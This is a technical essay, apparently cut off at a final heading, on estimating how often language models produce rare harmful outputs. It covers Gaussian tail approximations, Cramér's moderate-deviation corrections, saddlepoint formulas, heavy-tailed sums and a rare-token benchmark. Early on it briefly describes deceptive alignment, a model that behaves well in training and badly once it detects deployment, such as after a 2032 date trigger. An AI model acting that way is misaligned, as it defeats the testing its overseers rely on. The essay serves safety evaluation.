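# Judging Whether a Language Model's Rare Harmful Output Lies in the Central, Moderate or Large-Deviation Range

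## What is being estimated, and why does the range matter?

Low-probability estimation is the task of working out how often a machine-learning model produces a particular kind of output when that output is too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define it with three ingredients: a model $M$, a formally specified input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which fixes how likely each possible prompt is, and a yes-or-no test $C$ applied to the model's output. The quantity wanted is

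$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,],$$

the chance that a random prompt from $\mathcal{D}$ leads to an output that meets the test. In a safety setting $C$ might be a "catastrophe detector", the term in Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* for a test of whether an action proposed by the model would cause large-scale harm.

An evaluator can estimate the probability of a common behaviour by running the model on $n$ random prompts and taking the fraction that meet the test. This breaks down once the probability falls well below $1/n$, where $n$ random inputs provide almost no information, as Wu (2025) notes in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. For example, if 65,536 random prompts yield no harmful output, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above roughly $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The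 sample would almost always contain no harmful outputs whether the true probability was $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-12}$.

Such small probabilities matter partly because models answer so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces about one harmful output a day. At a billion queries a day, a probability of $10^{-9}$ gives the same rate.

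The other reason is distribution shift, where the prompts a model receives in use differ from those in testing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly once it detects that it has been deployed. Wu and Hilton suggest looking for it with an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment prompt some probability, however small. The bad behaviour might then be very rare under that distribution but common in deployment.

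### From a prompt to a margin

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For a given prompt, it computes a number called a logit for each token, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. Text generators usually convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the results, and then draw the next token at random. Before applying softmax, they divide the logits by a setting called temperature, and lower temperatures make the tokens with the highest logits more likely. At temperature 0, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. Wu and Hilton work at temperature 0, so each prompt has exactly one outcome and all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt.

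They also reduce the test $C$ to its simplest form: did the model output one chosen token $t$, the target? Writing $\ell_i(x)$ for the logit of token $i$ on prompt $x$, the target wins when its margin

$$m_t(x) = \ell_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} \ell_i(x)$$

is positive. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use this definition. The formula printed by Wu and Hilton takes the maximum over all tokens, the target included, so that read literally the difference can never exceed zero. The discrepancy makes no difference on prompts where the target loses, and with rare targets those are nearly all the prompts anyone samples.

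The margin measures how close the target came to appearing, which a count does not. A target that falls short by 2 logits and one that falls short by 20 both count as zero. If the margins on ordinary prompts follow a recognisable pattern, an evaluator can try to extrapolate it to a margin of zero and estimate the probability that the target appears, even without ever having observed it.

The simplest way to extend it uses two numbers, the mean margin $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ across random prompts. For a rare target $\mu$ is negative, and the standardised distance

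$$z = \frac{0 - \mu}{\sigma}$$

is the number of standard deviations between a typical margin and the point where the target takes over. If the margin followed a Gaussian distribution (the normal or bell curve), the probability would be the area of the upper tail beyond $z$:

$$\Pr[m_t > 0] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\tfrac{z}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right] \approx \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{z\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

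where erf is the standard error function and the approximation on the right is good for large $z$. Wu and Hilton's baseline method, Gaussian Logit Difference, rests on this idea.

Solving the formula for $z$ puts a probability of $10^{-5}$ at 4.26 standard deviations and $10^{-9}$ at 6.00, with the intermediate powers of ten at 4.75, 5.20 and 5.61. The probability therefore falls by four orders of magnitude in less than two standard deviations, so a small error in $z$ changes it greatly. Suppose an evaluator measures $z = 6$ and reports $10^{-9}$, but the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate. The correct $z$ is then 5.45, and the Gaussian probability is about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$, some 25 times higher than reported.

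An output with a true probability of $10^{-9}$ has a *Gaussian-equivalent distance* of 6.00 by definition. Its measured $z$ may be quite different, because the real margin need not be Gaussian. The difference between the two numbers measures the error from treating the margin as Gaussian.

### Which distribution is meant

The phrase "Gaussian logits" has at least two meanings. Here it refers to the distribution of a single margin, for a single target token, as the prompt varies.

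Elsewhere the phrase refers to the spread of logits across the vocabulary on one prompt. *Top-$n\sigma$* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) plots the logits that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave to its whole vocabulary on one question from a reasoning dataset. Most tokens formed a Gaussian-like mass, and the highest logit was about 10 standard deviations above the mean. That figure describes how far the top token stood out from the others on that prompt. It cannot be used in the tail formula above because it doesn't measure how often a lower-ranked token would have the highest logit on other prompts.

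Sampling the output adds another source of randomness. Angell and colleagues fix the query, sample many responses from the model, and ask what share are harmful. At temperature 0, that share could only be 0 or 1 for any query. Parulekar and Liu make the same distinction between their own problem, which has random inputs and fixed decoding, and that of Angell and colleagues, which has a fixed prompt and random completions.

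A rare output has a probability and a $z$ only relative to a specified input distribution. The same target token can lie 3 standard deviations away on Python code and 7 on Spanish text.

### Shape: skewness and kurtosis

Mean and variance fix a Gaussian completely, but they say nothing about asymmetry or about the weight of the tails. Two further numbers describe those. For a quantity $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

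$$\text{skewness} = \frac{E[(X-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{E[(X-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3.$$

Positive skewness means a longer tail on the upper side, and positive excess kurtosis means heavier tails than a Gaussian of the same variance. Both are zero for a Gaussian. The mean and variance are the first two cumulants, and skewness and excess kurtosis are rescaled versions of the third and fourth. Cumulants are convenient because they add when independent quantities are summed.

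In an invented example, a prompt has 36 token positions. Each position independently adds 1 logit to the target's margin with probability 0.1, and otherwise adds nothing. One position's contribution has mean 0.1, variance 0.09, skewness 2.67 and excess kurtosis 5.11, so its distribution is far from a bell curve. The sum of all 36 is much closer to one, with mean 3.6, variance 3.24 (a standard deviation of 1.8), skewness 0.44 and excess kurtosis 0.14.

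Now let the margin equal this sum minus a fixed handicap. With a handicap of 14.5 logits, the target wins only when 15 or more positions contribute. The mean margin is −10.9 and $z$ is 6.06. Because the sum is binomial, we can easily calculate its exact tail and compare it with the Gaussian formula. Smaller handicaps allow the same comparison closer to the mean.

| Handicap (logits) | Positions needed | $z$ | Exact probability | Gaussian formula | Exact ÷ Gaussian |
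|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 6 | 1.06 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 1.0 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 3.28 | $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 4.2 |
| 14.5 | 15 | 6.06 | $7.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $7.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | about 1,000 |

The mean and standard deviation in this example are exact, so the error comes entirely from the distribution's shape and not from sampling. A skewness of only 0.44 is enough to produce it. In the last row, the Gaussian-equivalent distance is about 4.8, while the measured $z$ is 6.06. If the skewness were reversed, the Gaussian formula would overstate the danger instead of understating it.

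### The three ranges

Probability theory sorts such distances into three ranges, according to how $z$ compares with the number $n$ of independent terms in the sum. In the central range $z$ stays bounded as $n$ grows, so the event is an ordinary fluctuation and the Gaussian formula works. In the moderate range $z$ grows, but more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. Each term has to shift only slightly, so the Gaussian formula works in the lower part of the range and needs corrections based on skewness and kurtosis further out. In the large-deviation range $z$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The average of the terms must then take a value it almost never takes, and its probability depends on the full distribution of the terms, which a mean and a few cumulants may describe badly. The limit theorems give the exact conditions for these statements. The last row of the table resembles the large-deviation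 case, since $\sqrt{36}$ is 6 and the target wins only if at least 42% of the positions contribute instead of the usual 10%. An evaluator who treats that row as central reports a risk a thousand times too small. The range is harder to judge for a transformer than in this example, because nobody knows in advance how many independent contributions a margin has.

In a well-known case of a misjudged tail, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs explained a fund's losses in August 2007 by "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that under a Gaussian, a move of 6 standard deviations should occur about once in a billion days, and one of 25 about once in $10^{135}$ years. Several such losses in a row are evidence that the Gaussian was the wrong model. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) shows how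 much the assumed shape can matter. The probability of exceeding 10 units is 1 in 203 under a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with tail exponent 2, but less than $10^{-23}$ under a Gaussian. The two distributions share a scale parameter but not a standard deviation, because the t distribution has infinite variance. It is an extreme alternative, and whether anything like it describes logits has to be measured.

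### The benchmark

The main evidence on language models comes from a benchmark that Wu and Hilton built to check estimates against known answers. It uses three small transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and computer code. All three have 512-dimensional internal activations and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

There are eight input distributions, with prompts between 21 and 34 tokens long:

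- strings of hexadecimal characters
- capitalised word pieces of the kind found in Python names
- Python tokens ending in a colon
- Python tokens beginning with "if"
- the opening "He screamed" or "She screamed", followed by capital letters and punctuation
- English words
- Spanish tokens
- a patterned prompt that pairs letters with words

Wu and Hilton draw each token independently, so the English prompts are strings of unrelated words rather than sentences. They developed their methods on the first four distributions and ran them on the last four only once the methods were final.

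To obtain reference probabilities, the researchers ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts per distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, both with hexadecimal prompts, had fewer than 256 such tokens, so the researchers used all of them.

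Each estimation method could then make roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls. Wu and Hilton chose this number so that plain counting would almost never find a target. That holds for most of the range but not for its upper edge. At a probability of $10^{-5}$, the expected number of hits is 0.66, and the chance of at least one is a little under a half. At $10^{-9}$, that chance is below 1 in 10,000.

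The reference values are themselves imprecise for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu, who reuse the benchmark, note that a token with probability $10^{-9}$ should appear only about four times in $2^{32}$ prompts, which leaves a relative standard error of about 48%. A method's estimate could therefore differ from the reference value by half and still be correct. At $10^{-5}$, the expected count is about 43,000 and the error is about 0.5% by the same calculation.

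The target tokens are not harmful in themselves. A single token stands in for harm because a computer can check for it instantly, billions of times over. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out, and the behaviour that causes real concern probably involves long stretches of generated text or actions in the world. Their formal definition allows richer tests, though the benchmark includes none. For instance, a test for "the model writes buggy code" could ask a second model whether the output contains bugs and check whether the reply ends in "YES", which would make the event a precise yes-or-no property.

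## How far out does a Gaussian tail stay accurate?

The central limit theorem is the usual reason to expect a Gaussian margin. Its simplest form concerns a sum of $n$ independent terms that share one distribution with a finite variance. If $W$ is the sum after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and $Q(z)$ is the area under the standard Gaussian curve above $z$, then $P(W > z)$ approaches $Q(z)$ as $n$ grows, for any fixed $z$.

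The theorem holds $z$ fixed and gives no rate of convergence. An evaluator with a rare output has a particular $n$ and a $z$ of perhaps 4 to 6, and needs to know how far $Q(z)$ could be from the true probability. Mathematicians have bounded both the difference between these two probabilities and their ratio.

### Why a bound on the difference does not help

Berry in 1941 and Esseen in 1942 proved the standard bound on the difference. Suppose each term $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\beta = E|X|^3$. Then

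$$\sup_x \left| P(W \le x) - \Phi(x) \right| \le \frac{C\beta}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi(x) = 1 - Q(x)$ and the left side is the largest discrepancy at any point $x$. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, take $C = 0.4690$ as a value that works for every $n$, and recall Esseen's proof that no constant below 0.4097 can work. Their own theorem establishes that 0.4097 is enough once $n$ exceeds about $2\exp(10^{17})$. Whether it is enough for every $n$ remains open.

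To certify a probability near $10^{-9}$, an evaluator would want the right-hand side to be below $10^{-9}$. The smallest possible $\beta$ is 1, which occurs when each term is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Even then, $n$ must be at least $(0.469/10^{-9})^2$, or about $2.2 \times 10^{17}$. A better constant would barely change this. *On the absolute constants in the Berry-Esseen type inequalities* (2011) traces the best proven value from 0.7655 in the 1980s to 0.4748, and the whole improvement from 0.7655 to 0.4690 reduces the required $n$ by a factor of less than three. With 0.4097, $n$ would still need to be about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$.

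The bound is weak in the tail because it has to hold at the $x$ where the error is largest, which is usually near the centre. In the example of 36 token positions, the Gaussian formula's absolute error was about $1.7 \times 10^{-3}$ at $z = 3.28$ and only $7 \times 10^{-7}$ at $z = 6.06$, but the smaller error made the estimate a thousand times too low.

### Cramér's theorem on the ratio

Harald Cramér, a Swedish mathematician who also worked on insurance, wanted to know how far the Gaussian could mislead an insurer about the total of many claims. Cramér's *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* appeared in French in 1938, and Hugo Touchette published an English translation in 2018. Cramér first tried an absolute bound of the kind above. It kept the ratio of the two tails close to 1 only while $z$ stayed below about half the square root of $\log n$, which is 1.9 for a million terms.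 He then studied the ratio directly and found that, for $z > 1$,

$$\frac{P(W > z)}{Q(z)} = \exp\left[\frac{z^3}{\sqrt{n}}\,\lambda\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\right]\left[1 + O\!\left(\frac{z \log n}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\right],$$

provided that $z = o(\sqrt{n}/\log n)$. Here $O(\cdot)$ stands for a quantity no larger than a constant times the expression in brackets, and $o(\cdot)$ for one that becomes negligible beside it as $n$ grows. The function $\lambda$ is a power series whose coefficients come from the cumulants of a single term.

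The theorem requires independent terms with a common distribution. It also requires Cramér's Condition A, that the average of $e^{hX}$ is finite for every $h$ in some interval around zero. In effect, each term's tails must fall at least exponentially fast. Bounded, Gaussian and exponential terms qualify, but terms with power-law tails do not. Under a further Condition B, that part of the distribution has a density, Cramér could drop the $\log n$ and allow any $z = o(\sqrt{n})$. Touchette notes that later results seem to make Condition B unnecessary.

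The proof also explains where the corrections come from. It uses exponential tilting, which reweights every outcome by $e^{tW}$ so that high values become more common. Let $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ be the skewness and excess kurtosis of the whole sum, and define the cumulant generating function

$$\psi(t) = \log E[e^{tW}] = \frac{t^2}{2} + \frac{\gamma t^3}{6} + \frac{\kappa t^4}{24} + \cdots$$

Under the tilted distribution the mean of $W$ is $\psi'(t)$. Choosing $t$ so that $\psi'(t) = z$ therefore moves the rare event to the centre. Undoing the weights gives an exact identity,

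$$P(W > z) = e^{-[tz - \psi(t)]}\; E_t\!\left[e^{-t(W - z)};\, W > z\right],$$

where $E_t$ is an average under the tilted distribution, restricted to outcomes with $W > z$. That average concerns ordinary fluctuations around the new mean, so the central limit theorem applies to it and it comes out close to its Gaussian value. Most of the discrepancy between the two tails lies in the exponent, which for a Gaussian would be $z^2/2$.

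Solving $\psi'(t) = z$ term by term gives

$$t = z - \frac{\gamma z^2}{2} - \frac{(\kappa - 3\gamma^2)z^3}{6} - \cdots,$$

and substituting this into the exponent gives

$$tz - \psi(t) = \frac{z^2}{2} - \frac{\gamma z^3}{6} - \frac{(\kappa - 3\gamma^2)z^4}{24} - \cdots$$

The leading corrections to the Gaussian tail are therefore

$$\log\frac{P(W > z)}{Q(z)} \approx \frac{\gamma z^3}{6} + \frac{(\kappa - 3\gamma^2)\,z^4}{24} + \cdots$$

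These are Cramér's first two coefficients, rewritten for the sum instead of a single term. If one term has skewness $\gamma_1$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa_1$, the sum has skewness $\gamma = \gamma_1/\sqrt{n}$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa = \kappa_1/n$.

The first correction is in an exponent and grows with the cube of the distance, so a skewness that hardly matters at $z = 2$ can dominate at $z = 6$. The second correction contains $-3\gamma^2$ because skewness also changes how much tilting the event requires, so it can be negative even when the sum has positive excess kurtosis.

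The contributions to a language model's margin will not share one distribution, and they may not be independent. A later form of the theorem avoids both assumptions. Döring, Jansen and Schubert (2021), in *The Method of Cumulants for the Normal Approximation*, consider any variable with mean 0 and variance 1 whose cumulants satisfy

$$|\kappa_j| \le \frac{(j-2)!}{\Delta^{j-2}} \quad \text{for all } j \ge 3.$$

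The conclusion has the same form as Cramér's, with $\Delta$ in place of $\sqrt{n}$, and holds up to distances proportional to $\Delta$. However, the theorem gives weak numerical guarantees. In a version with explicit constants, which needs the cumulant bound only up to a finite order, $\Delta^2$ must exceed 395,000 before the guaranteed relative error at $z = 6$ can fall below 100%. The actual error is often far smaller, so the formula is more useful as an approximation to test on examples than as a source of guaranteed error bounds.

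### The three ranges, defined exactly

The ranges describe how $z$ changes as $n$ goes to infinity.

| Range | Behaviour of $z$ | Approximation to the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Central | stays bounded | Gaussian; the ratio tends to 1 |
| Moderate, lower part | grows, with $z/n^{1/6} \to 0$ | Gaussian; the ratio tends to 1 |
| Moderate, upper part | $z/n^{1/6}$ does not tend to 0, but $z/\sqrt{n} \to 0$ | Gaussian times the exponential of the corrections |
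| Large deviation | $z/\sqrt{n} \to c > 0$ | exponential decay in $n$, at a rate set by the terms' whole distribution |

The power $1/6$ comes from the skewness correction, which equals $\gamma_1 z^3/(6\sqrt{n})$. This correction vanishes when $z^3$ is small compared with $\sqrt{n}$, that is, when $z$ is small compared with $n^{1/6}$. If $z$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/6}$, the ratio tends to a constant other than 1. If $z$ grows faster, the ratio goes to infinity or to zero, depending on the sign of the skewness. *Martingale central limit theorems in $p$-Wasserstein distance* (2026) quotes a sharper form from Petrov's textbook, in which the relative error is at most a constant times $(1 + z^3)/\sqrt{n}$ for $z$ up to a constant multiple of $n^{1/6}$. Neither the range nor the size of the error can be improved in general.

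If the terms have no skewness, the first correction is $\kappa_1 z^4/(24n)$, and the Gaussian tail stays accurate for $z$ up to the scale $n^{1/4}$. If the terms are skewed, the skewness correction alone keeps the tail accurate up to the same scale, a result that *Mod-phi convergence I* (2013) also obtains. The term in $z^j$ has size $z^j/n^{(j-2)/2}$, so further corrections extend the range to $n^{3/10}$, then $n^{1/3}$, and so on, approaching $\sqrt{n}$ without reaching it.

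At $z = c\sqrt{n}$ every correction is proportional to $n$, and none is negligible beside the others. Cramér's Theorem 6 gives the tail in this case as a constant times $e^{-\alpha n}/\sqrt{n}$, where $\alpha$ depends on $c$ and on the full distribution of a term. The Gaussian tail has $c^2/2$ in place of $\alpha$, and the two generally differ, so even the logarithm of the Gaussian probability is off by a fixed proportion. In the moderate range the logarithm is right to leading order, although the probability can be wrong by an enormous factor. Cramér also pointed out that a sum of bounded terms has a maximum, beyond which the true probability is zero but the Gaussian tail is still positive. For the 36 token positions, that maximum is at $z = 18$.

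Authors use "moderate" in several ways. *Cramér type moderate deviations for self-normalized $\psi$-mixing sequences* (2018) applies the term to the whole range of Cramér's expansion, up to $o(\sqrt{n})$. The "moderate deviation principle" in Döring and colleagues describes only the logarithm of the probability. An evaluator who reads that the Gaussian holds for moderate deviations should check whether the claim concerns the ratio of the true tail probability to the Gaussian one or only the logarithm, since these are very different standards when probabilities are small.

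Strictly, a single pair of numbers such as $n = 36$ and $z = 6$ belongs to no range, because the definitions concern what happens as $n$ grows. In practice the size of the corrections is a better guide. Keeping the skewness correction below 0.1, so that the Gaussian is off by about 10%, requires

$$n > \left(\frac{\gamma_1 z^3}{0.6}\right)^2.$$

For terms with skewness 2, this means about 66,000 terms at $z = 4.26$ and 520,000 at $z = 6$. For terms with skewness 0.1, about 1,300 are enough at $z = 6$, so the number of terms alone doesn't determine whether the Gaussian tail is accurate.

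### A worked example with 100 exponential terms

Take 100 independent exponential variables, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Their sum has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, so $z = 6$ corresponds to a sum above 160. The sum follows a gamma distribution, and its exact tail is

$$P(S > 160) = e^{-160}\sum_{k=0}^{99}\frac{160^k}{k!} = 1.442 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The Gaussian tail at 6 standard deviations is $9.87 \times 10^{-10}$, and the true probability is 146 times larger. A Gaussian tail has that probability at 5.13 standard deviations. The Berry–Esseen bound for this sum guarantees only that the Gaussian formula is within 0.113 of the true probability.

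An exponential term has skewness 2 and excess kurtosis 6, which gives the sum $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.06$. The first correction is $0.2 \times 216/6 = 7.2$. The second is $(0.06 - 0.12) \times 1296/24 = -3.24$. Döring and colleagues derive the complete series for a gamma variable, which in this case is

$$\frac{z^3}{3 \cdot 10} - \frac{z^4}{4 \cdot 10^2} + \frac{z^5}{5 \cdot 10^3} - \cdots$$

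Adding its terms one at a time at $z = 6$ gives the following estimates.

| Corrections included | Log ratio | Ratio to Gaussian | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Up to $z^3$ | 7.20 | 1,339 | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Up to $z^4$ | 3.96 | 52 | $5.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Up to $z^5$ | 5.52 | 248 | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Up to $z^6$ | 4.74 | 114 | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
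| Up to $z^7$ | 5.14 | 170 | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Up to $z^8$ | 4.93 | 138 | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Whole series | 5.00 | 148 | $1.46 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Exact answer | 4.98 | 146 | $1.44 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The corrections alternate in sign, and the estimates approach the true value from both sides. The full series is 1.6% too high because it corrects only the exponent and omits the small remaining factor in Cramér's theorem.

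An evaluator would seldom have reliable values for cumulants beyond the fourth. With skewness alone, the estimate is nine times too high, and with skewness and kurtosis it is almost three times too low. Both estimates are much more accurate than the Gaussian one, and in this case the true value lies between them.

The series converges here because each correction is somewhat less than $z/10 = 0.6$ times the size of the one before. Beyond $z = 10$ the corrections would eventually grow. For the 36-position sum, the first two corrections are already too large to be useful at $z = 6.06$. They are $+16.4$ and $-25.2$, which give partial sums of $16.4$ and $-8.8$, while the true log ratio is 6.9.

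### The saddlepoint approximation

The trouble with the series lies in expanding the exponent in powers of $z$. If the cumulant generating function is available, that step is unnecessary. The saddlepoint approximation solves the tilting equation exactly and uses the result directly. The best-known version for tail probabilities is the formula of Lugannani and Rice (1980), whose ingredients *SINR Outage Evaluation in Cellular Networks* (2017) writes out. For a sum $S$ with $K(t) = \log E[e^{tS}]$ and a threshold $s$, first find the $t$ for which $K'(t) = s$. Then compute

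$$w = \sqrt{2\,[ts - K(t)]}, \qquad u = t\sqrt{K''(t)}$$

for a threshold above the mean, and approximate the tail by

$$P(S > s) \approx Q(w) + \phi(w)\left(\frac{1}{u} - \frac{1}{w}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The quantity $w$ is a corrected distance, and the second part adjusts for the spread of the tilted distribution. Simpler saddlepoint formulas become infinite at the mean, as *Robust and accurate data enrichment statistics* (2010) explains, and Lugannani and Rice removed that defect, so their approximation covers the centre and the tail together.

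For the 100 exponentials, $K(t) = -100\log(1-t)$. Solving $100/(1-t) = 160$ gives $t = 0.375$, so $w = 5.099$ and $u = 6$. The formula gives $1.708 \times 10^{-7} - 0.266 \times 10^{-7} = 1.442 \times 10^{-7}$, which differs from the exact answer by about 0.002%.

The gamma distribution is an easy test for the saddlepoint approximation. Döring and colleagues show that the approximation to the gamma density has the right shape everywhere and is wrong only by a constant factor very close to 1. The 36-position sum is a harder test because it takes only whole-number values. The whole-number version of the formula, which replaces $t$ by $1 - e^{-t}$ in $u$, gives $7.13 \times 10^{-7}$ for 15 or more positions. This is within 0.3% of the exact probability, $7.11 \times 10^{-7}$, at a point where the correction series is useless.

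General guarantees are weaker than these examples suggest. *Order Estimates for the Exact Lugannani–Rice Expansion* (2013) notes that the formula is strictly an asymptotic result for large $n$, although financial engineers use it freely as a practical approximation. *Saddlepoint approximations for plug-in resampling* (2024) proves a bound on its relative error for finite samples, but the bound loosens as the threshold moves further into the tail. *SINR Outage Evaluation in Cellular Networks* reports that the formula can return a negative probability, or one above 1, for highly skewed or heavy-tailed variables.

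The method also needs $K(t)$ at the tilted point, and for a language model's margin nobody has that function in closed form. Estimating it from samples of the whole sum is difficult because the average of $e^{0.375S}$ depends mostly on sums near 160, which ordinary samples almost never contain. Samples of the individual terms would be much more informative, because the tilt raises each exponential term's mean only from 1 to 1.6, and single terms of that size are common. An evaluator who could split the margin into independent terms could therefore estimate $K(t)$ from ordinary data.

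### Negative skewness reverses the error

If every exponential term changes sign, the sum keeps the same standard deviation and excess kurtosis, but its skewness becomes $-0.2$. An upper-tail event at $z = 6$ now means that the original 100 exponentials total less than 40, which has probability $1.21 \times 10^{-15}$. The Gaussian approximation still gives $9.87 \times 10^{-10}$, about 820,000 times the true probability.

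In this direction all the corrections are negative, so they no longer offset one another. The first two total $-10.44$, but the true log ratio is $-13.61$, so the corrected estimate is still 24 times too high. The Gaussian-equivalent distance is 7.92. Reversing the sign of the skewness, with the same measured $z$ and kurtosis, thus changes the sum's tail probability by a factor of about $10^8$.

The Gaussian is much more accurate when the sum has no skewness. If each of the 100 terms is the difference between two independent exponentials, the sum is symmetric with an excess kurtosis of 0.03. The kurtosis correction at $z = 6$ is then 1.62, which suggests a tail five times the Gaussian one. The Lugannani–Rice formula gives a ratio of about 3.5.

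### When one large term causes the event

In all these examples, many terms contribute to the deviation. When the 100 exponentials sum to more than 160, the terms are typically larger than usual overall, with an average near 1.6. Cramér's theorem depends on this collective shift, and Condition A ensures that it is the most likely way for a large deviation to occur.

Terms with heavier tails offer another route. Vogel (2022), in *Quantitative bounds for large deviations of heavy tailed random variables*, describes the result: the chance that the sum takes a very large value is asymptotically the chance that a single term takes that value. In symbols, far enough out,

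$$P(S > x) \approx n\,P(X > x).$$

Probabilists call this the principle of one big jump. No tilting parameter can produce it, since $E[e^{tX}]$ is infinite for every positive $t$ and the saddlepoint equation has no solution.

The distance at which the single term takes over depends on how heavy the tails are. Suppose $P(X > x)$ falls roughly like $e^{-x^a}$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, a shape known as a stretched exponential. Reaching $z$ standard deviations collectively has a probability of about $e^{-z^2/2}$. Reaching it through one term, which must be about $z\sqrt{n}$ in size, has a probability of about $e^{-(z\sqrt{n})^a}$. The two exponents are comparable when

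$$z \approx n^{a/(2(2-a))}.$$

Döring and colleagues give this argument and show that the scale is a real boundary that a better proof could not extend. The moment condition, that the average of $e^{\delta|X|^a}$ is finite for some $\delta > 0$, is named after Linnik, who studied such cases around 1961. At $a = 1/2$ the boundary is $n^{1/6}$, the same power that skewness imposes on light-tailed sums. Heavier tails lower it. At $a = 1/4$ it is $n^{1/14}$, which is only 2.7 for a million terms.

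The Gaussian approximation fails even sooner for power-law tails. *Large deviations for the branching random walk with heavy-tailed associated random walk* (2026) recalls a theorem that Nagaev published in 1979 for terms whose tails fall like $x^{-p}$ with $p > 2$, and explains it by one big jump, in which a single term makes the sum large. Equating the Gaussian tail probability with the probability of such a jump, to leading order, puts the end of the Gaussian region near $z = \sqrt{(p-2)\log n}$. With $p = 4$, this is 3.0 for a hundred terms and 5.3 for a million. The sum has finite variance and obeys the central limit theorem, but ten thousand times as many terms extend the Gaussian region by little more than two standard deviations.

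The usual corrections to the Gaussian can fail badly, as a symmetric example from Burov (2026), *A Gaussian-Remainder Hierarchy for Sums of Random Variables with Big-Jump Statistics*, shows. Each term has density $\tfrac{1}{4}e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, and Burov plots the exact distribution of a sum of 50. The Gaussian fits the centre but falls too fast in the tails. The sum's standard deviation is 77.5, so $z = 6$ means a total above 465. The probability that at least one of the 50 terms exceeds 465 is about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 250 times the Gaussian tail probability. The skewness is zero and the excess kurtosis is 0.444. Inserting these into Cramér's formula adds 24 to the exponent and gives a probability of about 25, which is impossible. All the cumulants exist, but the series built from them has no range of convergence.

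Burov's remedy keeps one term's exact distribution, replaces the other $n - 1$ terms with a Gaussian, and subtracts the Gaussian part that would otherwise be counted several times. The result follows the exact curve from the centre into the far tail. Its errors are largest around the crossover, where more than one unusually large term may contribute, and treating two terms exactly reduces these errors. The method requires the distribution of a single term, including the part of its tail that causes the jump. Methods in Wu and Hilton's benchmark could draw up to 65,536 samples. In this example, that many sampled sums would have only about a 1.6% chance of containing even one term above 465.

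*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that one variable can dominate a large sum even when the tails are light, though it notes that researchers have no agreed definition of this single-term principle. One variable can dominate when its contribution to a margin has a much larger variance than the rest. The far tail of the margin then follows that contribution's distribution, however many small terms accompany it.

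## How is the distance to the harmful output measured?

The simplest distance to use in these formulas is $z$, estimated from sampled margins. Another is how far the model's internal activations would have to move from their usual values to make the target the top token. The two distances are equal when the target has a single competing token, but they can differ when it has many.

### Sampling error in $z$

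Suppose the evaluator runs $n$ random prompts and computes $z$ from the sample mean and sample standard deviation. For large $n$, a standard calculation gives the variance of the result as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left[1 + \gamma z + \frac{(\kappa + 2)z^2}{4}\right],$$

where $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are the margin's skewness and excess kurtosis. For a Gaussian margin the bracket is $1 + z^2/2$, so at $z = 6$ with 65,536 prompts the standard error is about 0.017. An error of that size changes the Gaussian probability by roughly 10%. An excess kurtosis of 3 would raise the standard error only to 0.026.

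Wu and Hilton say that far fewer samples would be enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation accurately. With 4,096 prompts, the standard error at $z = 6$ is 0.068, and an error of that size changes the estimated probability by a factor of about 1.5.

Assuming a Gaussian shape is a much larger risk than sampling error. At $z = 6$, a skewness of 0.1 multiplies the tail probability by about 37, according to Cramér's first correction. A skewness of only 0.003 would have as much effect as the sampling error from 65,536 prompts. Running more prompts makes $z$ more precise, but it doesn't correct the error from applying a Gaussian formula to a margin that isn't Gaussian.

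### The shortest accepting vector

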